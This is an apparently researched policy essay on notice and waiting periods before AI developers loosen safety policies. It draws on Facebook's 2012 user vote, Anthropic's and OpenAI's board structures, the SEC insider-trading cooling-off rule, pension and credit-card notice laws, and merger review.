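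EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) gave a preliminary count of 589,141 votes for keeping the old documents and 79,731 for the changes. Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012) put turnout at 0.067% of about a billion users. The result would have been binding only if some 300 million people had voted, about 450 times as many as did. Facebook was therefore free to ignore it and end user voting.

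AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) quotes Facebook's explanation that the system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". This is partly fair, because 7,000 comments is a tiny number on a site with a billion users. But Facebook had set the thresholds both for forcing a vote and for winning one, and users could easily reach the first but had practically no chance of reaching the second.

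The 2009 protest achieved more than the 2012 vote, although similar shares of Facebook's users objected each time. In 2009, 150,000 people protested, about 0.08% of roughly 200 million users. In 2012, 589,141 people voted to keep the old rules, about 0.06% of a billion. Facebook gave in to the protesters even though no rule required it to, whereas in 2012 it could cite a vote that had fallen short of the threshold. The formal procedure may therefore have made the objections easier to dismiss, but Facebook was also much bigger and more secure by then, which could explain the difference by itself.

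Unlike the members of most company bodies, Facebook's users hadn't been chosen by the managers who proposed the changes. They also had an obvious interest in their own privacy, while an AI developer's users have a weaker interest in its safety policy. Someone who uses a chatbot to write code gains little from safeguards against biological weapons and may find them annoying.

A developer that tried a user vote anyway would need a reachable threshold. If half a million votes had been enough, the opponents would have won in December 2012, but fewer than one user in a thousand would have decided for everyone else. Sweden's rules reduce this problem by putting any referendum on election day, when most people are already voting, but a company has no comparable day.

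### Anthropic's annual meeting and its Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An annual shareholder meeting held between two board votes could now change some of the company's directors, but public shareholders would have little say in which ones.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, gives a company owned by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Those matters include electing the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven normally decides how to cast the founders' votes. Four people can therefore decide who those directors are.

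HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the company fills its seven seats:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting a majority of the votes |
| One | The Trust nominates a candidate, and the board's nominating committee must consent |

The three seats that shareholders fill are a poor substitute for an election. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, is one of the two people who propose changes to Anthropic's safety policy, so he would help choose the second group that decides on them. The founders also have a lot of money at stake, since they own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the share sale. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep about $30 billion, and the charities would also gain from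 a higher share price. The founders do sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, as when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the month it went public, but a check on their decisions shouldn't depend on their own judgement.

The Trust is more independent. According to Anthropic (2026), its trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They elect some of the company's directors and can remove them, so they could in principle replace three of the seven between two votes 90 days apart.

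Three new directors couldn't defeat a policy that the other four supported, so the Trust would also need the seventh director or one of the three whom shareholders elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust chooses four of the seven, but the Trust can't choose the fourth without the nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also a founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee.

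Nothing forces the Trust to use its power, either. An election opens seats whether or not anyone is unhappy with the people in them, whereas the trustees would have to dismiss directors they had chosen themselves. The trustees also don't always fill their board seats promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four was vacant in early October 2026. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the six directors had split evenly over a looser safety policy.

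The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so nobody outside the Trust votes on them. Bernanke joined in July 2026, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. According to loops, the agreement governing the Trust isn't public. On Zvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which gives its members a reason to avoid a direct confrontation.

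The annual meeting may become an even weaker substitute. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board will become staggered once most of the founders have left and their special voting stock has ended. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only two or three of the seven seats would normally come up for election in a given year. Shareholders would then have a real say in the election, but a united board could lose three seats and still pass the policy again.

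Anthropic could make the second decision more independent by giving that vote to the Trust. At present the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the safety policy. The policy could instead require the board to vote, publish the text and wait 90 days for the Trust to confirm it. The people deciding the second time would then have no shares and wouldn't have proposed the change, but the Trust would in effect have a veto.

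### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, although The Paypers reports that it may list its shares as early as 2027. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose new directors. If its board voted twice on a looser policy, a year apart, the same people could vote both times. Any new directors would owe their seats to colleagues who took part in the first vote.

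The safety committee of OpenAI's board has a narrower job than the full board, so its members may pay more attention to what a policy change removes. The committee already receives material updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, whereas leadership can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework itself. OpenAI could require the committee to approve any loosening 90 days after leadership does. That would be better than asking leadership to vote again, because different people would cast the second vote.

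But the committee belongs to the same board that oversees the company's leadership, and no outside vote would change its members during the 90 days. The Foundation's mission is to make AI benefit humanity, but it also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more money for that mission when the company does well.

### A staff ballot

Employees could vote on loosening a safety policy without waiting for anyone's seat to open. They are also better placed than Facebook's users to cast an informed vote, since there are far fewer of them and many understand what the old policy required. Anthropic has already created a class of stock that gives employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters but no right to profits, so it has a way to count their votes.

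Staff could vote on changes to the policy, but the managers who propose those changes also decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. A fast-growing company could have a noticeably different workforce by the time of the second vote. To reduce this problem, it could restrict that vote to people who worked there on the day of the first. A secret ballot would protect those who voted against their managers.

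The more serious difficulty is that employees could lose money by blocking a looser policy. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's share sale should make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. If blocking the change delayed a launch and the share price fell 10%, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $100,000. Some would still vote against the change, particularly those who joined because of the company's safety practices. Anthropic could let only its safety staff vote, but they own shares too, and managers decide who works on safety.

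## Did a cooling-off period stop executives from timing their share sales?

Since 2023, American executives who want legal protection for planned share sales have had to wait about three months between making a plan and selling. The wait almost ended sales within 90 days of making a plan. Researchers disagree about whether it also cut executives' profits from inside information. Executives can still cancel a planned sale when they expect good news.

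### How executives used trading plans

US law prohibits executives from selling shares in their own company on the basis of important information that investors don't have, such as poor results due next week. Executives often have such information, so even an innocent sale is legally risky. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, gave them a defence called Rule 10b5-1. An executive with no inside information can write a plan that fixes the amount, price and dates of future sales. She may then sell under the plan even if she has since learned bad news.

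The original rule had no minimum wait, so executives could adopt a plan and sell shares the same day. They weren't supposed to have inside information when they adopted it, but outsiders could rarely establish what they knew. Terren Peizer, the chief executive of Ontrak, began selling three days after adopting a plan, while he knew about the undisclosed loss of a major customer. He was convicted in the first criminal prosecution for insider trading under such a plan.

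Researchers had suspected for years that other executives were timing their sales too. *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) found that sales under trading plans tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly. Executives with plans also timed their sales better than colleagues without them. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal calculated that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have if they had waited three months.

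Executives could also exploit their freedom to cancel plans. Suppose an executive adopted one plan to sell in March and another to sell in September. If she learned in February that bad news was coming in the spring, she could keep the March plan and cancel the September one. If the news was good, she could cancel the March plan and keep the September one. Each plan might look innocent when she adopted it, but she would be using inside information to choose between them.

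### The terms of the 2022 amendment

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022, and the wait took effect on February 27, 2023. The current text is in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A director or senior officer can use the defence only if nobody sells under the plan until the later of two dates:

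- 90 days after she adopts the plan
- two business days after the company publishes its financial results for the quarter in which she adopted it, in its quarterly or annual report

The wait can't exceed 120 days, however late the report is. Take a company whose quarter ends on March 31, 2026, and which files its report on Wednesday, May 6:

| Plan adopted | 90 days later | Two business days after the report | 120 days later | Wait ends |
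|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | April 5 | May 8 | May 5 | May 5 |
| February 2 | May 3 | May 8 | June 2 | May 8 |
| March 16 | June 14 | May 8 | July 14 | June 14 |

The SEC's final rule, *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), explains the two dates. Quarterly results are the most regular kind of inside information, and the second date normally keeps an executive from selling before investors have seen them. But the executive may also know about a merger or a colleague's departure, and that news could come out later than the results. The 90-day minimum allows time for more of this news to become public before the executive can sell.

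The SEC based the length of the cooling-off period partly on how long inside information stays valuable. One analysis it cited found that plan sales earned unusual profits for up to 60 days after adoption, but for 120 days or more if the plan contained only a single sale. Another suggested that the information stayed valuable for three to six months. In Jagolinzer's study, bad news arrived 72 days after adoption on average. The SEC first proposed a flat 120 days but shortened the wait after companies and law firms objected that it would discourage people from using plans. It admitted that the research didn't identify a precise number.

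If an executive changes the amount, price or timing of her sales, the rule treats the change as cancelling the old plan and adopting a new one, so the cooling-off period restarts. Otherwise she could adopt a meaningless plan today, wait 90 days and then rewrite it using what she knew by then. Administrative changes, such as new account details, don't restart the period.

An executive must also certify in her trading plan that she has no inside information and is acting in good faith. She generally can't have overlapping plans, and she can use a plan for a single sale only once in 12 months. She may set up a second plan to begin after the first, but if she cancels the first early, the second can't begin until a full waiting period has passed since the cancellation. The SEC refused to add an exception for financial hardship because someone would have had to examine each person's assets and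 debts.

Cancelling a plan involves no wait. The company only has to disclose the cancellation in its next quarterly or annual report.

An executive can also sell without a plan and avoid the wait, but she then loses the legal defence that a plan provides.

### Quick sales almost disappeared

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) analysed 174,634 share sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Before the amendment, 31.1% of plan sales with a known adoption date came within 90 days of the plan's adoption, compared with 1.7% afterwards. Most of the quick sales moved to between 90 and 120 days, so executives generally waited only about as long as they had to.

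The researchers checked whether the sales still drew on inside information by looking at how the share price moved afterwards. If executives often sell just before bad news, the shares will tend to do worse than the market after a sale. Shares did worse than the market after plan sales made before the amendment, but slightly better after those made since. With other factors held constant, the average return relative to the market rose by 1.9 percentage points over the 30 days after a sale and by 6.3 points over 180 days. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan shortly before their company missed its earnings forecasts.

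Changes in the stock market could have distorted these results, since share prices fell for much of 2022 and rose strongly after the amendment. Kim and colleagues therefore compared plan sales with other sales by insiders over the same period. Returns after the other sales also rose, but by less (0.8 points over 30 days). The difference remained when they left out the 2022 downturn. When they extended the earlier period back to 2006, the results were in the same direction but weaker.

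Executives switched to selling outside plans less than critics had feared. Those who had sold quickly in the past made far fewer plan sales after the amendment, but the number of their other sales stayed roughly constant, when switching would have raised it. Prices still tended to fall after these executives' sales outside plans, so the amendment didn't stop everyone from exploiting inside information.

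### Did executives' profits fall?

A second large study, *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025), linked 158,000 executive share sales to the dates when the sellers adopted their plans. Before the reform, sales made soon after adopting a plan and sales under single-sale plans earned substantial abnormal returns, meaning profits beyond what the general market would explain. The reform closed both loopholes, but executives' abnormal returns didn't decline.

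The researchers suggest two explanations. Some companies may have policed themselves before the reform, so it had less to prevent. Executives may also have made their opportunistic sales as soon as the new rule allowed. An executive who knew of bad news that would stay secret for five months could sell on day 91 and still avoid most of the loss.

Both studies found that quick sales stopped, and the clustering that Kim and colleagues found just after day 90 is consistent with executives selling as soon as the rule allowed. Both studies could be right about profits if they measured different things. The amendment could have made plan sales less profitable relative to other sales, as Kim and colleagues found, without reducing what executives earned overall. But if both measured the average profit on plan sales, one of them must be wrong, and the choice of comparison period could easily have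 affected the results.

The wait may not have caused all of the improvement that Kim and colleagues measured. Only about 29% of plan sales moved past the 90-day mark. For those sales alone to raise the average 30-day return by 1.9 points, their returns would have had to improve by about 6.5 points on average, which is a lot for one month. The improvement was also at least as large among executives who had never sold within 90 days of adopting a plan as among those who had, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The executives who had never sold that early were already waiting, so a longer wait can't explain much of their improvement.

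Neither study is conclusive. Kim and colleagues' comparison with other sales is a sensible way to account for the rising market, but the amendment may have made executives more careful about those sales too. The evidence is much stronger for a fall in quick sales than for any fall in profits.

### The rule or the company's lawyers?

Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, suggest that some of the improvement may instead have come from companies tightening their own insider-trading policies at about the same time as the SEC tightened its rule. Most public companies have such policies, which are often stricter than the law. For example, a company's legal department may have to approve every trading plan, and many companies prohibit ordinary sales in the weeks around their results.

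Companies and executives had reasons to change their practices even before the SEC required cooling-off periods. The SEC's chairman recommended waiting periods in September 2020, and over the next few years law firms told clients to review their policies. In November 2022, one firm advised companies to adopt cooling-off periods before the SEC required them. Prosecutors then announced the charges against Peizer on March 1, 2023, two days after the new rule took effect, which probably worried executives who were planning a quick sale.

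Kim and colleagues found the largest improvement at companies where quick sales had been common. They take this as a sign that the amendment worked where companies' own controls were weak. Honigsberg and Jackson reply that these companies also had the most room to improve their controls, but they consider the two explanations complementary, since a legal change may work partly by prompting companies to tighten their procedures.

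The longer waits, though, seem to be mostly due to the binding rule. Despite advice to wait longer, quick sales made up around 30% of plan sales throughout the two years before the amendment, then dropped almost to zero as soon as it took effect. The figures are incomplete, because only about half of plan sales before the amendment came with an adoption date. But if voluntary reform had been enough, the share should have started falling earlier.

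A company's lawyers can act on its behalf to turn down an executive's plan to sell shares. AI companies have no equivalent check when their leaders want to loosen a safety policy, because the lawyers work for those leaders.

### Waiting compared with telling people

Investors can normally learn about an executive's plan to sell shares before the first sale, because the company has to disclose new plans in its quarterly report and the cooling-off period usually lasts until just after that report. Without this disclosure, the period could pass without anyone outside the company knowing about the plan.

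In theory, a longer wait can hurt ordinary investors if executives have to announce their sales early. *Disclosing and cooling-off*, by Yang and three colleagues, presents a mathematical model of insider trading. If executives don't have to announce their sales, a longer wait helps ordinary investors, because inside information loses value as it leaks out or the company's situation changes. If they do, the share price adjusts and they can't make excess profits however short the wait is. A longer wait then only delays when the price fully reflects their information, and in the meantime better-informed traders can take advantage of ordinary investors.

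The second result probably doesn't carry over to AI policies. It depends on the share price adjusting when an executive announces her plans, which protects ordinary investors without their having to do anything. When a developer announces a looser safety policy, nothing adjusts until people read the announcement and act on it, so they need time as well as information.

The evidence on cancelled plans suggests that late disclosure does little to stop executives from timing their cancellations. Kim and colleagues collected 311 cancellations that companies disclosed between June 2023 and June 2025, leaving out plans that had expired and those of executives who had left. Share prices tended to rise after a cancellation, as they would if executives were keeping their shares because they expected good news. The public learned of a cancellation 82 days later on average. Nobody has comprehensive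 figures from before the amendment, so cancellations may have been even better timed then.

Faster disclosure seems to have worked better for gifts of shares. An executive who gives shares to charity can get a larger tax deduction if the price was high on the day of the gift, and some appeared to choose a favourable date afterwards. The amendment cut the average time before disclosure from about 55 days to five. The suspicious peak in prices around the gift date then disappeared for gifts worth more than $1 million. The American state laws on AI give a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, which is closer to the old rule for gifts than to the new one.

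### What the wait cost

A cooling-off period can also harm people who did nothing wrong. An executive who suddenly needs money for a house may have to wait three months or sell without protection. Some economists argue that insiders' sales help move share prices towards their true value, so restricting those sales could make prices less accurate.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that prices became slightly less efficient at companies where quick sales had been common. They compared share-price movements over a few seconds with movements over longer intervals. But in *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Ye, Zeng and Zhang compared companies whose insiders used plans with companies whose insiders didn't, and found no significant change on any of five measures. They also found that more people looked up the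 affected companies' regulatory filings, which suggests that outside investors may have done more research once insiders traded less on what they knew.

Some companies stopped using plans after the amendment. Past share sales at these companies had predicted falls in the share price, which wouldn't be expected if the companies had left only because of the extra paperwork and delay. They seem to have left because the new rule made it harder to exploit inside information. Other companies started using plans after the amendment, and their share sales showed no sign of opportunism.

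The AI companies that most want to make sudden policy changes might likewise be the least likely to adopt a voluntary notice period. The others would also have less incentive than executives do, because an executive who accepts the wait gets a defence against a serious charge, while an AI developer that promises 90 days' notice currently gets nothing comparable.

### Loosening a policy before the test results come out

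An AI developer also has inside information, because it sees its own test results before anyone else. Suppose early tests on March 1 suggest that an unfinished model will cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. The company loosens the relevant rule on March 5, completes the tests in April and releases the model on April 20. Its published report truthfully states that the model met the company's standards. The company has acted on information the public didn't have, like an executive who adopts a trading plan just before bad results come out.

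A 90-day wait would have kept the old rule in force until June 3. The company would have had to meet that rule, delay the launch or propose the change by January 20, well before the early tests.

A certification like the SEC's would be useful for AI safety policies too. When Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, for example, such a rule could have required it to certify that no model in testing was likely to need the old protections. Anthropic couldn't have honestly certified this if it expected Claude Opus 4 to need them.

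But a developer has more control over what it knows than most executives do, because it decides when to run a test. An executive can't stop the company's sales figures from coming in. A developer could propose a looser rule the day before testing the model, and its certification would be true.

The comparison is weakest after the information becomes public. An executive's advantage ends once the share price reflects bad results, but a developer may still want the looser rule years after publishing a bad test result. The SEC could therefore base its waiting period on how soon share prices fell after executives adopted their plans, but there is no similar figure for AI policies.

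Cancelling is also less of a problem in itself for AI policies than for share sales. An executive who cancels a sale may profit from good news that other investors haven't heard, but an AI developer that withdraws a proposed loosening just keeps its stricter rule. Still, a developer that can freely withdraw proposals could propose a looser rule before every launch and withdraw the proposal whenever the model passed its tests, much as executives once kept several trading plans and dropped the ones they didn't need.

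## What do people do with advance notice that a promise will be cut?

American law makes companies warn people before cutting some promises, such as pension benefits and credit card terms. People can use the warning if they can leave, bargain or sue. The warning is rarely their only protection, because the same laws also stop companies from changing most of what people have already earned or borrowed on the old terms. Customers and staff could make some use of notice that an AI developer planned to weaken its safety policy, but most people exposed to a catastrophe have no relationship with the developer that they could end.

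### Pension members get 45 days

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, regulates most private-sector pensions in the United States. Federal law generally bars an employer from reducing pension benefits that employees have already earned. The employer can reduce what they will earn from future work, but section 204(h) of the Act requires the plan's administrator to tell them before any significant reduction takes effect.

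The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice requirements for certain pension plan amendments* normally requires 45 days' notice before a cut. Only 15 days' notice is required for plans with fewer than 100 members, plans shared by several employers, and most plans making cuts because of the sale of a business. Fifteen days used to be the general rule, according to the Federal Register (1995). In some mergers, members can be told of a cut to early-retirement benefits up to 30 days after it takes effect. American state laws on AI take roughly the same approach to every material change to a safety framework, allowing notice after the change has been made.

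The administrator must notify each member who stands to lose a significant amount, some former spouses, and any union that represents the members. The administrator has to send the notice on paper or electronically, in a way that is likely to reach each person, so just posting it somewhere isn't enough. An AI developer could email its staff and business customers, but it has no address list for everyone a dangerous model might harm.

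The notice must describe the old and new formulas in language that an average member can understand, and let each member work out roughly how much they will lose. One of the regulation's examples is a 49-year-old who earns $50,000. Under the new formula, her work until she is 65 will earn her a pension of $657 a month. The notice expresses this as an average of 0.57% of her final pay for each year worked, compared with 1.5% under the old formula. On the same assumptions, the old formula would have given her about $1,730 a month for the same work.

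A notice also can't leave out information if the omission makes the rest misleading. OpenAI's April 2025 change log would probably have broken that rule because of its entry on competitors.

Pension law also deals with two problems that came up earlier with AI policies. If a plan's benefits depend on a second document, a change to that document counts as a change to the plan, so an employer can't avoid giving notice by putting the benefit formula in another document. And an administrator who gives notice before the employer has formally adopted a cut must give notice again if the employer then materially changes the cut. Sweden's rule on identical text serves the same purpose as this second requirement.

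### What happens if the employer keeps quiet

The penalty depends on how serious the failure was. A failure within the employer's control is "egregious" if it was intentional or if most members didn't get most of the information they were entitled to. Members then receive the better of the old and new benefits.

Members keep the better benefits only until their notice period ends. In the regulation's example, a cut was due to start on January 1, 2003, but members weren't properly told until May 16. They kept the better benefits until June 30, 45 days later. The employer lost six months of savings before the cut went ahead.

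After a less serious failure, the cut can take effect on time. According to the regulation, members may still be able to sue under another part of ERISA. The Fourth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, said section 204(h) itself gives members a remedy only for egregious failures. The employer may also owe a tax under the U.S. Code's *Failure of applicable plans reducing benefit accruals to satisfy notice requirements*, unless it took reasonable care and corrected the mistake within 30 days of when it should have noticed.

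An employer has some discretion to skip the notice by deciding that a cut is too small to need one. If the administrator reasonably concludes that a reduction isn't significant, the law doesn't treat the failure to give notice as egregious. The state AI laws give developers similar discretion.

The pension penalty would be a useful model for AI policies because it denies the company the benefit of a change it didn't announce. With a fine, the company could pay and keep the change. But an employer can pay back missing pension benefits, while a developer that released a model under an unannounced looser rule couldn't undo any attack the model had already helped someone carry out, even if it took the model off its own servers.

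### Card holders can leave

Credit card companies used to raise interest rates on money that customers had already borrowed. They did this to nearly a quarter of existing accounts in one year between 2007 and 2008, costing customers at least $10 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Report Finds Deceptive Credit Card Practices Remain Widespread* (2009). The Credit CARD Act of 2009 largely prohibited the practice, but let companies raise rates on future purchases after 45 days' notice.

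| What the company wants to do | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Reduce pension benefits already earned | It generally can't |
| Significantly reduce pension benefits from future work | Normally 45 days' notice |
| Raise the interest rate on an existing card balance | It generally can't |
| Raise the interest rate on future card purchases | Normally 45 days' notice, and customers can cancel |

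The U.S. Code's *Limits on interest rate, fee, and finance charge increases* lets a credit card company raise the rate on an existing balance only in some cases. For example, the company can do so when a customer is 60 days late with a minimum payment, but it must reverse the increase within six months if the customer then pays on time. It generally can't raise any rate in the first year of an account.

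The law also limits what customers can do with the notice. Suppose a company announces a higher rate on March 1. If a customer owes $2,000 at the end of March 15, that balance keeps the old rate. If she spends another $500 on March 20, the company can charge the new rate on that $500 from April 15. Without this cut-off, she could borrow as much as possible during the 45 days and keep the old rate on all of it.

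The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2009) explains that a customer who doesn't want the new terms can reject them and cancel the card before they take effect. The company can't then demand the whole balance at once. It can require her to pay it off over five years or more, or it can raise the percentage of the balance she must pay each month to at most twice what it was. The right to leave would be much less useful to someone with a large debt if she had to repay it all first.

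Two other American rules are similar. The WARN Act generally requires larger employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, with exceptions such as unforeseeable business problems. Workers can't prevent the layoff, but they can look for another job while still being paid. The Federal Trade Commission has treated it as unfair or deceptive for a company to collect personal data under one privacy promise and then apply a looser one to the same data.

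The pension, card and privacy rules all distinguish between people who have already relied on a promise and people who haven't. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to an existing card balance may be a model that people already use. A rule could let the developer loosen its policy for new models while requiring it to keep the old safeguards on released ones. This would protect customers who had built products around those safeguards but do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because the next model is usually more dangerous than those already released.

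### Did card companies race to raise rates before the law applied?

Card companies had plenty of warning of the new rules. The Federal Reserve adopted its own restrictions in December 2008, effective July 2010. Congress then passed the CARD Act, which protected existing balances sooner, from February 22, 2010, but that was still nine months after the president signed it. Companies argued that the requirements were too onerous to introduce all at once, according to the Woodstock Institute's *Credit card issuers use final days before consumer protections*.

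Consumer groups accused the companies of using the delay to raise rates while they still could. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Top credit card issuers appear follow own rules* reported that the eight largest issuers were raising rates for more customers than usual. Pew Charitable Trusts examined nearly 400 cards from July 2009 and found that banks' lowest advertised rates had risen by more than 20% since December 2008, so a 10% rate would have become more than 12%. Over about the same period, the share of bank cards whose terms allowed increases on existing balances rose from 93% to 99%.

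Rates clearly rose in those months. The *CARD Act Report* (2013) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dates the increase from early 2009 to February 2010, and Mondaq's *CFPB signals additional concerns about consumer credit card market* puts it at 2.3 percentage points on average. But the United States was also in a deep recession, when lenders expect more customers to default. The CFPB, the regulator that took over responsibility for the Act, declined to say how much each cause contributed.

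The best way to separate the two causes is to compare cards the Act covered with cards it didn't. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, does this using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. The recession affected both consumer and small-business cards, but the Act covered only consumer cards. If banks had been racing to beat the deadline, interest charges should have risen faster on consumer cards than on small-business cards. The researchers found no evidence that they did, and they cite a study by Jambulapati and Stavins that reached the same conclusion.

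This comparison is more convincing than the rise in advertised rates, which can't show what would have happened without the Act. Its weakness is that most banks run consumer and business cards from the same unit and might have raised rates on both together, but they faced no deadline on business cards. The popular story that card companies exploited the delay on a large scale therefore looks doubtful, though some may have done so.

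Congress had guarded against early rate increases by requiring companies to review, every six months, any increase they had made since January 1, 2009, almost five months before the Act became law. The requirement covers increases based on market conditions or a customer's credit risk, and companies must consider lowering the rate again.

The card companies had their opportunity because a stricter rule was delayed. A notice period for weakening an AI safety policy would delay a looser rule, so the developer would gain nothing by rushing to act under the old one. But if the same delay applied to tightening, a developer could announce a stricter rule and release a model before it took effect. Similarly, a developer that promised in January to start giving notice from July could make all the changes it wanted before then.

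### Information did less than prohibition

The CARD Act's limits on fees had a much larger effect than its attempt to inform customers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the limits saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. People with low credit scores saved the most, about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for everyone else. The researchers found no sign that banks made up the money by charging more interest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two Years After Credit CARD Act* (2011) found that advertised rates on purchases had stayed level over the previous year.

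The information appeared in a new box on the monthly statement, which showed how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years instead of making only the minimum payments. The share of account holders paying at the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved card holders at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of the savings from the fee limits.

The box is different from advance notice of a change, and the study doesn't measure how many customers cancelled a card during the 45 days. Still, it suggests what to expect when a law relies on busy people to read something and act on it, even when acting would save them money.

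Much of the saving on fees came from changing what happened to customers who did nothing. Banks could no longer charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. Among people with low credit scores, the fall in these fees made up more than half of the total reduction. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Report Finds Credit Cards More Transparent, Yet Problems Remain* confirmed in March 2010 that companies could no longer raise rates on existing balances at will, which protected customers whether or not they opened their mail.

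### Who could use notice of a weaker safety policy?

A card holder bears the whole cost of a higher interest rate, so she has a good reason to read the notice. The risk from a weaker AI safety policy is spread over everyone. Suppose a looser rule adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which most people would consider serious. But if the victims could be any of the world's eight billion people, each customer's own risk rises by only 1 in 800 million a year. A customer who saves an hour a week with the model would keep using it, even if he had read the notice and believed it.

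Business customers have more reason to object when the change affects them directly. A bank that gives a developer confidential data would care if the developer planned to weaken its security, and could ask for the old standard in its contract. The bank would gain less from defending a rule on biological weapons. Shareholders in a listed developer could sell their shares faster than anyone else could leave, but selling wouldn't protect them from a dangerous model. The share price might even rise if investors expected the looser policy to increase profits.

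Staff can threaten to resign during the notice period, which gives the developer's leaders a reason to reconsider, because they would struggle to replace a whole research team in 90 days. Resigning after the change takes effect mostly removes an objector from the company. Many staff would know about the change before the public did, but public notice would let them discuss it with outside experts and journalists without revealing a secret.

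Some people who have no contract with the developer could also protect themselves. If a developer announced that it would soon relax the limits on its models' hacking abilities, software companies could spend the notice period fixing weaknesses in their products. A notice period wouldn't have warned Hugging Face of its break-in, because no change to OpenAI's framework caused the attack, but a company in its position could act on a warning. Preparing for an engineered pandemic is much harder, and 90 days would hardly be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

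Criminals could read the notice too. If Anthropic had announced in February 2025 that in May it would stop protecting model weights against certain employees, a thief would have learned which employees to approach. This risk is a reason to leave technical details out of a notice, but a weaker reason to give no notice, because the developer eventually publishes the looser policy anyway and the old protection stays in place during the notice period.

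Nearly everyone else has no way to leave, bargain or sue. A pension member can go to court because she is entitled to a particular benefit, but a safety framework doesn't entitle members of the public to anything, and under the American state laws only an attorney general can enforce it. Most people would have to rely on public campaigns or on officials acting for them during the notice period.

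## What changes when an authority can block the change during the wait?

Under US merger law, companies must report a large deal and wait before completing it, and while they wait, officials can ask a court to stop it. Officials rarely do, but when Congress exempted smaller deals from the wait, mergers between competitors rose sharply, so the rule had probably been deterring some of them. None of the three state AI laws gives officials a similar chance to stop a developer from loosening its safety policy.

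### How companies get a merger past the agencies

For years, American officials could sue over harmful mergers but had no right to advance notice of them. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, rivals exploited this through "midnight mergers", which they completed quietly in the hope that the businesses would be impossible to separate by the time officials found out. Even when officials won in court, judges often wouldn't undo a finished deal. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce.

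FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the process:

1. The buyer and seller file forms about the deal, their businesses and their industry. From February 2025, deals generally had to be worth more than $126.4 million before this duty applied.
2. The companies wait 30 days, or 15 for some deals, such as cash offers to shareholders. The agencies can end the wait early.
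3. If one of the agencies needs to know more, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the wait ends.
4. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied with the request. If the agency still hasn't acted, they can complete the deal.

The agency has to persuade a federal judge to stop a deal before it closes. Under the U.S. Code (2017), it also needs a judge to extend the wait further after the second request.

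A buyer can give the agencies more time by withdrawing its filing and resubmitting it within two business days, which restarts the first 30 days. The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) explains that the buyer can do this once without paying a new fee if it hasn't received a second request and the deal hasn't materially changed. Buyers do this because the extra time may satisfy the agency and spare them a second request. Complying with one can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*.

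The length of the wait therefore depends on what the agencies and the companies do. Suppose both companies file on March 2, 2026:

| What happens next | When the wait ends |
|---|---|
| The agencies ask for nothing more | April 1 |
| The buyer withdraws on March 30 and refiles on April 1 | May 1 |
| An agency issues a second request on March 25, and both companies comply by June 15 | July 15 |

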